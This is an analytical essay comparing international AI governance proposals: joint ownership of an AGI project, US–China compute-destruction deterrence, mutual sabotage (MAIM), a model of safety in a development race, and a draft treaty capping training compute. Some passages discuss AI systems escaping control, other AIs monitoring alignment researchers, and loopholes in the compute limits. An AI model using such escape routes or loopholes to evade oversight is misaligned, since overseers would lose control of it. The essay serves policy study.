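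The satellites covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. American control then declined, as expected. A permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, moved management away from COMSAT over several years, and made it easier for members to set up separate systems. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables followed, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

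In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill adapted this model in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI". Five of the project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the world's chipmakers depend on their industries. Chipmakers depend on Taiwan's industry too, but the plan leaves Taiwan out as a founder to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries, including China, could buy in as ordinary members, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

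The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would promise not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without its permission, and to let it check that permitted models could not do much to automate AI research. It would divide ownership as follows:

- The United States would own 52%.
- The other eight founders would own 15% between them.
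- Countries "in good standing" would receive 10%, half of it in equal shares and half by population.
- Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

A country could be in good standing without joining. It would have to refrain from attacking members, including by cyberattack, and from training models above the limit without permission. In return it could buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in products made with AI, and receive a share of the profits. The project would also promise not to use AI against the country's sovereignty. Countries that refused these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

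### Counting the votes

Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone with its 52%. Major decisions, which include choosing the contractor, setting limits on the AI's values, releasing a model and changing the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The United States could block any of these, since the rest of the world would have only 48% of the votes.

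The United States could not always pass decisions alone. If states held all the shares, it would need almost 15 more percentage points to reach two thirds, which would take nearly everything the other eight founders own. The nine founders together would have 67%, just over two thirds. All other countries together would have 33%, just under the third needed to block a decision, so however many shares they bought, they could not stop the founders when the founders agreed.

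The result changes if companies buy shares, because their shares carry no votes and the other owners' votes then count for more. If companies bought the whole 23%, states would hold the remaining 77%. The United States would then have 52/77 of the votes, or about 67.5%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority. Its share would be higher if the 10% for countries in good standing also carried no votes. The draft treaty suggests that it would not carry votes, since it lists influence over decisions among the benefits that only members get.

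| Who buys the 23% | Good-standing shares vote | US share of votes | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Yes | 52.0% | No |
| States | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | Yes |

States need to buy only slightly more than 1 of the 23 points to push the United States back below two thirds if the good-standing shares vote, but more than 11 if they don't. The project would also start in the position of the lower two rows, because it would sell the 23% in stages and nobody would vote with unsold shares.

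In those cases the founders' consent would be the only remaining check. Two thirds of the nine founders is six, so the United States would need five of the other eight, and any four of them could block it. If the other Five Eyes countries agreed, the United States would have to persuade just one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Most of the eight rely on the United States for their defence, which would make it risky for them to refuse.

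Forethought's draft treaty, an appendix to the proposal, omits even this check. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but does not mention the founders' consent. A United States with 67.5% of the votes could therefore hire the contractor, set the AI's values and rewrite the treaty without any other country's support. The omission may be an oversight in a draft that Forethought calls a work in progress, and adding one sentence would fix it. A cap on the American vote, like the 40% cap Intelsat adopted in 1973, would be a stronger safeguard, but the United States would be less likely to sign.

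Some of the most dangerous choices may not count as major. The draft lists deployment and the release of weights, but not the use of a new model inside the project to speed up its own research, which is how an intelligence explosion would probably begin. Unless the project's safety policy covered such use, the United States could order it by simple majority.

The timing of the renegotiation is another weakness. Intelsat's European members accepted American control in 1964 because they expected to catch up and bargain from a stronger position later, and they did. Intelsat for AGI would also begin with interim rules, which would last until 2045 or five years after AGI arrived, whichever came first. If one member gained a decisive advantage during those five years, its partners would bargain from a weaker position than when they joined.

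### If a member seizes the project

Votes only matter while the members respect them, so Forethought adds physical safeguards, mainly against the United States, which would host half of the project's data centres. The other founders would host the rest. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six founders. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres.

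If an American president seized the data centres on American soil, the government would still hold only one part of the encrypted weights and could not open the stored file. The other eight founders would hold enough parts to unlock the model and run it on their half of the computers. Barnard and colleagues wanted a similar balance in 1946, in which a similar plant on its own territory would protect each country against a seizure.

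Splitting the weights protects a stored file better than a running model. Chips normally need readable weights to run a model, so a government that took over a data centre while the model was running might be able to copy it. That government might also have made a copy earlier, so the other members would need a way to check for hidden models. The United States would take a risk too, because six of its partners could combine their parts and unlock the weights without it.

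Kill switches would help with a running model if the host could not disable them first. Their value also depends on how many founders must act together to use them. If any one founder could shut everything down, each of the nine governments could halt the project by mistake or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, and a hacker would need to break into only one of the nine systems. If several founders had to agree, a takeover might be complete before they did.

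Even if the safeguards worked, the balance might not last. The United States would control its half of the computing alone, while eight governments would have to coordinate the other half. A country that seized a nuclear plant in 1946 would have needed about a year to make a bomb, which would have given the others time to respond. If AI can speed up its own development as much as some forecasters expect, a lead of a few weeks might be enough to upset the balance.

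### Losing control of a joint project

International ownership does not make a model easier to align. A joint laboratory would use much the same methods as a private one, and possibly the same staff, so its system could escape control in the same way.

Supporters reply that a monopoly gives the laboratory time to be careful. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal for MAGIC, argues that a worldwide cap on computing would let the consortium study how to control powerful systems without being drawn into a race. Forethought makes a similar argument in favor of Intelsat for AGI.

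The project's training runs would be perhaps three or ten times as large as a rival's. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rival would need about one year to close a threefold gap and about two years to close a tenfold one. A rival that stole the weights would catch up at once. A lead of one or two years would be useful if researchers are close to solving alignment, but not if they need decades.

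A project that has time to be careful may also not use it. MAGIC must stop unless it can show that its systems are safe. Intelsat for AGI would instead follow a safety policy that needs two thirds of the votes, so the United States could block a policy it found too strict. Requiring a large majority makes a project cautious only about steps it can't take until the members agree, such as releasing a model under these rules. If starting a large training run needed the same majority, caution would be the default there too.

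A single laboratory may also be worse at noticing its own mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Secrecy makes mistakes even harder to notice. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves controlled so much secret information in the 1940s that he could win arguments about how long the American monopoly would last by pointing out how little his opponents knew. His estimate was wrong by more than fifteen years. The head of a closed AI project could dismiss outside critics of its safety work in the same way.

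A joint project could therefore reduce the danger from racing, and fewer developers would mean fewer chances of an accident. It would help less with the danger that comes from nobody yet knowing how to control the system, where MAGIC's willingness to stop matters more than its international ownership.

### A monopoly with several owners

Forethought lists concentration of power among its main doubts about an international project. How serious it considers the risk depends on the alternative. A joint project would put more limits on any single leader than one run by the American government alone, but it would concentrate power more than several well-regulated companies would.

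The argument for a coalition is that each government fears losing power to the others, so it will watch them and insist on checks. Forethought also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so it is very unlikely that most of a group would. Suppose each founder has an independent 10% chance of having a leader who would misuse the project. The risk would be 10% if the American government ran it alone, but about 1 in 23,000 if misuse needed the United States and at least five of the other eight founders.

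That figure is far too optimistic. Political movements spread across borders, so the chances are not independent, and a determined American leader could put pressure on allies or seize the data centres. For anything a simple majority can decide, the risk would still be 10%. But even a much smaller reduction in risk would be worth having, and it is the best reason to prefer a joint project to a national one.

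This mutual restraint does little for people outside the coalition. The nine governments may still agree on policies that favour all nine, and the rest of the world could not outvote them. The equity set aside for countries in good standing is also split into small shares. A country with 17% of the eligible population would get less than 0.9% of the project. The founders could decide that a country was no longer in good standing and cut it off. The promise to respect its sovereignty would also be hard to enforce against the owners of a superintelligence.

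Forethought acknowledges that a project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate, but thinks it would be less feasible, because a veto in the Security Council could paralyse it and authoritarian governments would demand concessions. MacAskill's plan avoids the deadlock of 1946 largely by leaving the main rival out of the founding group. China could buy shares, but it could not get enough votes to block a decision, and it would have to stop its own frontier training. If China refused, the project would have a monopoly only among allied countries, and its members would be racing China with much larger training runs than before.

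## Several developers kept level and able to stop one another

A joint project would still put the most capable AI in one organisation, and the country with the most votes and data centres might take it over. Governments could instead leave several developers in place and stop any of them from getting far ahead. They might agree to publish research and raise a common ceiling on capability together, or they might threaten to wreck the project of any rival that tried to pull ahead. The AI Futures Project's Plan A uses both methods. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, proposed in 2025, can rely on threats alone.

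### Plan A from 2029 to 2040

In Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect.

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres that train frontier models would then publish their designs, training methods and alignment techniques, which would let outsiders look for dangerous practices and hidden biases. Data centres that serve customers would stay private.

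From the early 2030s, companies would train more capable models under a shared ceiling. According to Astral Codex Ten, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would stay in business and sell their models worldwide, while both governments raised the ceiling at the same time and rate. Other countries would follow the rules with little say over them, in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

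The scenario gives an example of how governments would decide what to allow. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after their release. The method could be very profitable, but it would undermine the safety tests that developers run before release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents take up the dispute, bargaining and threatening each other until Xi Jinping accepts a ban that also binds the United States.

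*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with rules. One of the plan's authors replied that openness and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. He or she also offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone could design one.

During the pause in the mid-2030s, nobody assumes that the AIs working on alignment are trustworthy. They run in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them.

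Countries with equally good AI would not stay equally powerful if one used it more aggressively. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If they began at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

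In the scenario, governments give the AIs the final say over a few powers around 2040, including the use of nuclear weapons, if researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Human leaders still make policy, but an AI could refuse to help one of them stage a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, although Astral Codex Ten would let the AIs wait until 2100 if they needed that long to make it safe.

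The ceiling and the pause serve prevention, but only for a limited time. Public research and help for lagging companies serve non-monopolisation. Sometimes one aim limits the other. For example, the models that the parties release to the public are supposed to be bad at AI research. This makes runaway acceleration less likely but leaves the most strategically valuable ability with the people who run the guarded data centres.

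Inspection could also concentrate power inside each country. Plan A would cap the computing used for fully private AI services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, but allow up to 100 billion for services that make no promise to delete users' data. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that governments could then read almost anything that a business or political campaign did with AI. The plan's author answered that surveillance would probably be worse in most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries had frontier AI, and that the plan could work with a much larger private share. A larger share would help only if governments kept to it, and the threats that enforce the deal are meant to deter foreign cheating, not a government's spying on its own citizens.

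### Destroying each other's computers

To deter cheating, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", which Forethought describes in detail. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need the same kind of messages from the United States. If either government caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

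Both governments would have to act quickly. If an intelligence explosion took less than a day, inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation would be too late. A country that cheated could copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere before the strike and use them to rebuild. It could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought suggests barring each country's forces from the area around its own data centres.

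If a third power such as Europe caught up, it might put some of its data centres within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European project, and could not stop one that Europe and China ran together.

Forethought's main doubt is whether governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy both countries' computing or try to win the race. Destroying the computing would immediately hurt Chinese companies and citizens. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could soon rebuild, so most of the physical economy might be destroyed too.

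China would also end up further behind. Under the plan, each country stores as much computing as it had before the deal, safe from attack. Before a strike in 2040, China would have a bit more than half as much computing as the United States, and afterwards it would have about a tenth as much. An American government that wanted its old lead back might be tempted to look for an excuse to trigger the destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China might instead trigger it because the American economy depended more on AI chips. Each government would therefore have reason to fear a strike that had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

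As a remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and save time, but no one could overrule a false alarm. Governments would also have to trust AIs with this decision long before the plan expects AIs to have earned that trust.

Another option is to freeze the amount of hardware and let software improve slowly, which would leave anyone who cheated with fewer chips. But small, efficient models may reason in a form that people cannot read, whereas larger ones could write out their thinking in words. Better software would also be more likely than hardware to leak to covert projects. Forethought leans towards starting with a hardware freeze but is not sure which approach is safer.

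### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under Plan A, the United States and China must agree before either can hold the other's computers hostage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would threaten one another's AI projects even without an agreement, and that governments should make those threats more predictable. They called the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

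Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be feasible because frontier AI needs large data centres that are hard to hide underground, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to try for dominance.

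MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the idea, sets out the threats in order of severity. A government would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to allow inspections, discuss in advance which projects would provoke an attack, and avoid hardening their data centres in ways others would see as preparation for a bid for power.

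Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AIs develop better AIs with no people involved. This would be the fastest route to dominance and a likely way to lose control of AI, so even a country's allies might want to stop it. MAIM is mainly a way to prevent a monopoly, but it would also block one dangerous route to superintelligence. They hope it would work for some years, until states could set up something more reliable.

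### Would sabotage stop anyone?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argue that the threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter anyone. A government that continues its project and is sabotaged loses little more than if it had given the project up. If sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, a government that goes ahead still has a 10% chance of dominance, while one that stops has none. It therefore has little reason to stop unless sabotage would do it more harm than losing the project.

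Hendrycks and Khoja reply that going ahead would have other drawbacks for the government. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. If it kept going after several warnings, others would know its intentions and could justify stronger action. This answers the objection, but only by adding penalties beyond the loss of the project. MIRI regards such penalties as much more dangerous than attacks limited to AI, because they could lead to a general war.

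Sabotage might also cause only a delay. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restore an earlier one if someone corrupts the model. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In several tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Exercises are weak evidence about what real governments would do. Even a modest delay could be useful, though, if someone used the time to negotiate.

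Wildeford writes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the argument rests on four claims, including that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could get so far ahead when their AI programmes are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead could grow quickly once AIs did all the research. Their case for sabotage, like the argument for lasting dominance, therefore depends on how much AI can speed up its own development.

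### Knowing when to act

A threat to stop AI research at a certain point is useful only if other governments can tell when a project has reached that point. MIRI thinks "no people involved" is too late and too vague a threshold. A company can hand its research over to AIs gradually, so that no single step justifies an attack. The acceleration METR sees at Anthropic suggests this change is already under way, though nobody would say that AIs run the company's research alone.

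A developer may also cross the line unintentionally. A model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and further training or new tools can improve it after a government has judged it safe. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers MAIM's way of obtaining them circular, because governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to threaten it.

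AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments may watch the wrong things, because chips and data centres are easier to see than new algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials were surprised by how much the company had achieved with relatively little computing power. A government could also mistakenly attack a country that was buying chips for an ordinary cloud service. Spies sent to investigate might steal the research and speed up their own country's project.

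As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival crosses the line in a given year. Intelligence agencies would detect 90% of real crossings, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. An alarm would be correct only 27% of the time, because 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049) is about 0.27. A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project almost three times out of four. If it waited for better evidence, it might miss its chance to stop a real crossing.

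Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist even without MAIM. They also think a red line can be somewhat vague. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it by taking down the American power grid. But a country can easily avoid attacking a power grid, whereas an AI company approaches the line in its normal work.

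Researchers also disagree about how much time there would be for sabotage. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks recursion might take only days or weeks to produce superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Their answer is weaker in a world with as many chips as Plan A allows, because Forethought's estimates would leave much less time there.

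MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Other governments could detect these activities more easily, and a short delay in detecting them would matter less. But the threat would then apply to almost everyone developing advanced AI, not just to a country trying to dominate the rest, so MAIM would become a way to prevent the capability itself.

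Two of the RAND critiques propose relying less on attacking rivals. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances, along with greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, which they think could deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Resilience may make a government less afraid of a rival's lead and less likely to attack in a panic. But it conflicts with MAIM, which works better when each country's AI projects remain vulnerable.

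### More governments with an off switch

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM, proposed in 2026, would give many governments the power to stop AI projects. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure sites and coordinate development there. Member states could monitor the sites and shut them down, together or, in extreme cases, alone. Members could stop the organisation if it tried to seize power, and the organisation and other members could act against any country that built a secret project.

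Unlike MAIM, the proposal treats equal AI capabilities as insufficient. Governments with similar models could still compete to automate their industries and armed forces, and a country that replaced workers faster than its rivals might pull ahead. The organisation would therefore monitor both AI's capabilities and its uses. At first, it would make decisions by rules like those of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and West German coal and steel under joint control in the 1950s. Under the plan, Britain, France and the European Union would push for the organisation if the leading AI powers held back.

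More governments would be able to resist a takeover, but more of them could also stop the system for bad reasons. Suppose fifteen countries could each shut it down alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or to gain an advantage in another dispute. Someone would shut it down about once every seven years. Requiring several countries to agree would prevent most of these shutdowns but slow the response to a real emergency.

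### How this differs from nuclear deterrence

Both schemes' names recall mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking one another because the victim could strike back. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls Plan A's compute destruction a version of MAIM, but the two threats differ from each other and from nuclear retaliation.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Plan A |
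|---|---|---|---|
| What a government threatens | To devastate the attacker after a nuclear attack | To disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds | To destroy a cheat's computing, and probably lose its own |
| How it knows when to act | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Spies or inspectors judge that AIs have taken over AI research | Inspectors find forbidden research or training |
| Whether the strike would work | Enough weapons survive an attack to cause enormous damage | It would probably delay the project | It would destroy most of the hardware if it came in time, but copied weights could survive |

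In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps governments from striking. Forethought points out that the same fear could undermine Plan A, which depends on China being willing to destroy American data centres after a violation. China might leave them alone to avoid losing its own.

Evidence that an AI developer has found a dangerous new method is also less clear than evidence of a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a hypothetical world in which the only sign of a nuclear attack is agreement among experts who usually disagree. Leaders would hesitate to retaliate, and an enemy might count on their hesitation. Public research would make the evidence about AI better than in this example, but people would still have to decide whether a new method was dangerous.

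Hendrycks and Khoja find criticism based on the comparison with nuclear deterrence mostly unhelpful, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. This is closer to how MAIM would work, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States and China both have them, so even a strike on an isolated data centre could start a much larger conflict.

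### What racing teams know about one another

Public research would let governments see more of what their rivals were doing. A 2013 mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggests that this could make an unrestrained race more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe success at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe.

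The teams' best choices depend on what they know. In each case s cannot rise above 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses s = μ / (ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x / (1 + (n − 1)e).
- If everyone knows everything, the leading team chooses s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

The last formula follows from how much risk the runner-up will accept. The runner-up prefers winning with safety level t to letting the leader win with safety level s as long as t is greater than (1 − e)s. The leader has to stay ahead even if the runner-up drops to that level, so the highest safety level it can choose is s = Δ + (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ / e. A leader with a small lead over a bitter rival therefore takes very few precautions.

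With μ set at 2, the formulas give these average risks of catastrophe:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the risk here. Information about who is ahead also raises it, because teams that know they are in a close race cut their precautions. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but once it is completely safe, a larger lead brings no further benefit. The safety gained when leads are large therefore does not make up for the safety lost when they are small.

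Learning about rivals sometimes lowers the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. The risk is still zero when neither team knows even its own capability, but companies that test their own models cannot remain that ignorant.

The model seems to count against a regime that keeps developers level and publishes their research. If two teams are exactly equal (Δ = 0), know it, and have any enmity, the winner takes no precautions. If the deal collapsed, Plan A could leave its parties close to that position, and with the extra chips and algorithms that worry Forethought.

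While the deal holds, however, teams are not free to choose their own safety levels. Suppose inspectors require every team to keep s at 0.9. Among n equal teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning if all comply. A team that cuts its precautions slightly will win for certain unless inspectors catch it, in which case it drops out and another team wins. Cheating therefore improves a team's chance of winning unless the chance of getting caught is at least (n − 1)/n. That threshold is 50% for two teams, 80% for five, and 96% for 24, roughly the "dozens" in Plan A.

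A penalty beyond disqualification would make the inspectors' job easier. If enmity is 1 and a team that is caught also loses as much as a safe victory would have been worth, the necessary chance of detection for 24 teams falls from 96% to about 45%. The threat to destroy a cheat's computing could be such a penalty, if the other governments would really carry it out.

The model also assumes that the first team to finish gets all the benefits. Sharing them could make a rival's success less frightening, which would lower e and the temptation to cut precautions. Openness might also change how governments see the danger. In RAND's model of the race to AGI, each side decides whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Published evidence that a training method was unsafe could make acceleration less attractive to everyone, but evidence that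 a rival was about to win could make it more attractive.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, risk rises when teams know how capable each team is. Inspectors mainly need to know whether each team is obeying the rules. A regime could let them check this without publishing everyone's research, so rivals would learn less about how close the race was. But companies that were behind would find it harder to catch up, and the public would have to trust the inspectors instead of checking the research for itself.

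## A limit that no one may cross

A treaty to prevent superintelligence needs a rule that inspectors can apply before anyone has built one. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the parties first promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone on their territory do so. Nobody can tell how much further progress would produce one, so the parties also give up activities that "materially advance" toward it. Governments could argue about that phrase for years, so the draft defines it in numbers. MIRI released the draft in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published it again in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

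### The numbers

The rules for training depend on how many operations a run takes:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, it is illegal to train an existing model further, including any model older than the agreement.
- From 10^22 FLOP up to those limits, a developer needs approval, and officials can watch the run and pause it.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

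A separate limit covers hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes, must be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with the methods of 2025, and because it leaves some margin for those methods to improve. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that level. The limit is slightly below what developers used to train several models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). But it is far below what they used for the largest models. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Earlier arms control treaties have also set limits below existing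 levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

The AI agreement would not make anyone scrap a model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running the published models, but they might stop people from improving them much. The lower limit on further training is meant to do this.

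That lower limit may now matter more than the main one, because much recent progress has come from post-training. But neither the draft's definition of a training run nor its article on training specifies whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer could train an old model ten times with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time, adding nearly 10^23 FLOP without needing approval, and then continue. An annex could close this gap by counting all the training done on a model since the agreement began.

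The draft also closes another possible loophole. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that an 8-bit operation should count for only half as much as a 16-bit one. The draft counts whichever total is higher, so less precise operations still count in full.

### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training and hardware are meant to work together. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Large training runs keep chips busy perhaps 40% of the time, so 16 of them do about 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. On that hardware:

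- 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days;
- 10^23 FLOP takes about six months;
- 10^24 FLOP takes about five years.

Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic and busier chips, which would cut the five years to two. On either assumption, someone with an unmonitored cluster can easily reach the threshold where training requires approval, but would need years to reach the one where it is illegal.

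Someone with several clusters would not need to wait as long. Ten groups of 16 chips would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices and, if they could work together efficiently, would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to share a job, wherever they are. This makes the arrangement illegal, but inspectors would still have to find it.

### Two governments with a veto each

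The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, and might remain the only ones. The Council would make all its decisions unanimously. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training runs, test models and propose changes to the limits. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General to a four-year term.

Before training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer has to hand over the code and an estimate of the operations, and give officials supervised access to the data. The run may use only methods on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must then approve it in writing, and either may refuse. China could thus hold up a medical model in Boston, and the United States could do the same in Shanghai. Fear of retaliation might keep both countries from refusing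 unreasonably. It would give less protection to a developer in a third country, whose government has no inspector who could refuse approval in return.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, spread power more widely. Its 15-member council had permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected seats, and it made most decisions by majority. A developer could go ahead after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency asked for more time. The later version is more realistic about who must agree, since neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on this subject.

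Scher and colleagues value unanimity because it stops a single government from weakening the limits under short-term pressure, but it also stops a single government from tightening them. Suppose researchers discover a method that makes a limit of 10^24 FLOP unsafe, and the Director-General uses emergency powers to cut it to 10^23. The cut lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so either government could bring back the old limit by withholding its approval. In the 15-member version, a majority could have kept the cut in force. A safer rule would leave emergency cuts in place until both governments agreed to lift them, though the governments may be unwilling to give an appointed official that much power over their industries.

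### What stays legal

Most people would notice little change at first. Companies could keep running services such as ChatGPT on the models they already had. Hobbyists could keep their computers, since very few individuals own 16 H100s. Owners of large data centres would keep them but have to accept inspectors. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Factories would continue making AI chips unless the Council capped their output.

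The technical body could also exempt safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's summary adds scientific discovery and industrial automation to the narrow uses for which research could continue. Officials would have to judge whether a very large "narrow" model really was narrow, though the numerical limits are supposed to avoid such judgments about ability.

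Letting countries keep their chips is a compromise. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a government that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips intact, it could start at once. A hundred thousand H100s previously used for AI services could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP within weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this shorter breakout time because they think a ban on AI services would be much harder to win support for, and because they expect good monitoring and a firm response to deter violations.

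### Starting and ending the halt

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, and they outline one way to build up to it. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems every year, and warn each other before large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The agreement would take effect only after that, with 120 days to find and register every cluster above the hardware limit.

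Arms control has often grown this way, but developers are free to carry on during the steps before the agreement. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. If those steps took three years and that trend held, the largest training runs would use 125 times as much computing by the time the limits applied. Every model trained in the meantime would count as an existing model, and people could go on using it.

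The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues want an established consensus that methods of aligning superintelligence work before the halt is lifted, in addition to their conditions on misuse and a monitored project. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Since the Council must be unanimous, either government could keep the halt going after the other was satisfied. That protects against a hasty end, but it would give a government that lost patience a reason to leave the agreement.

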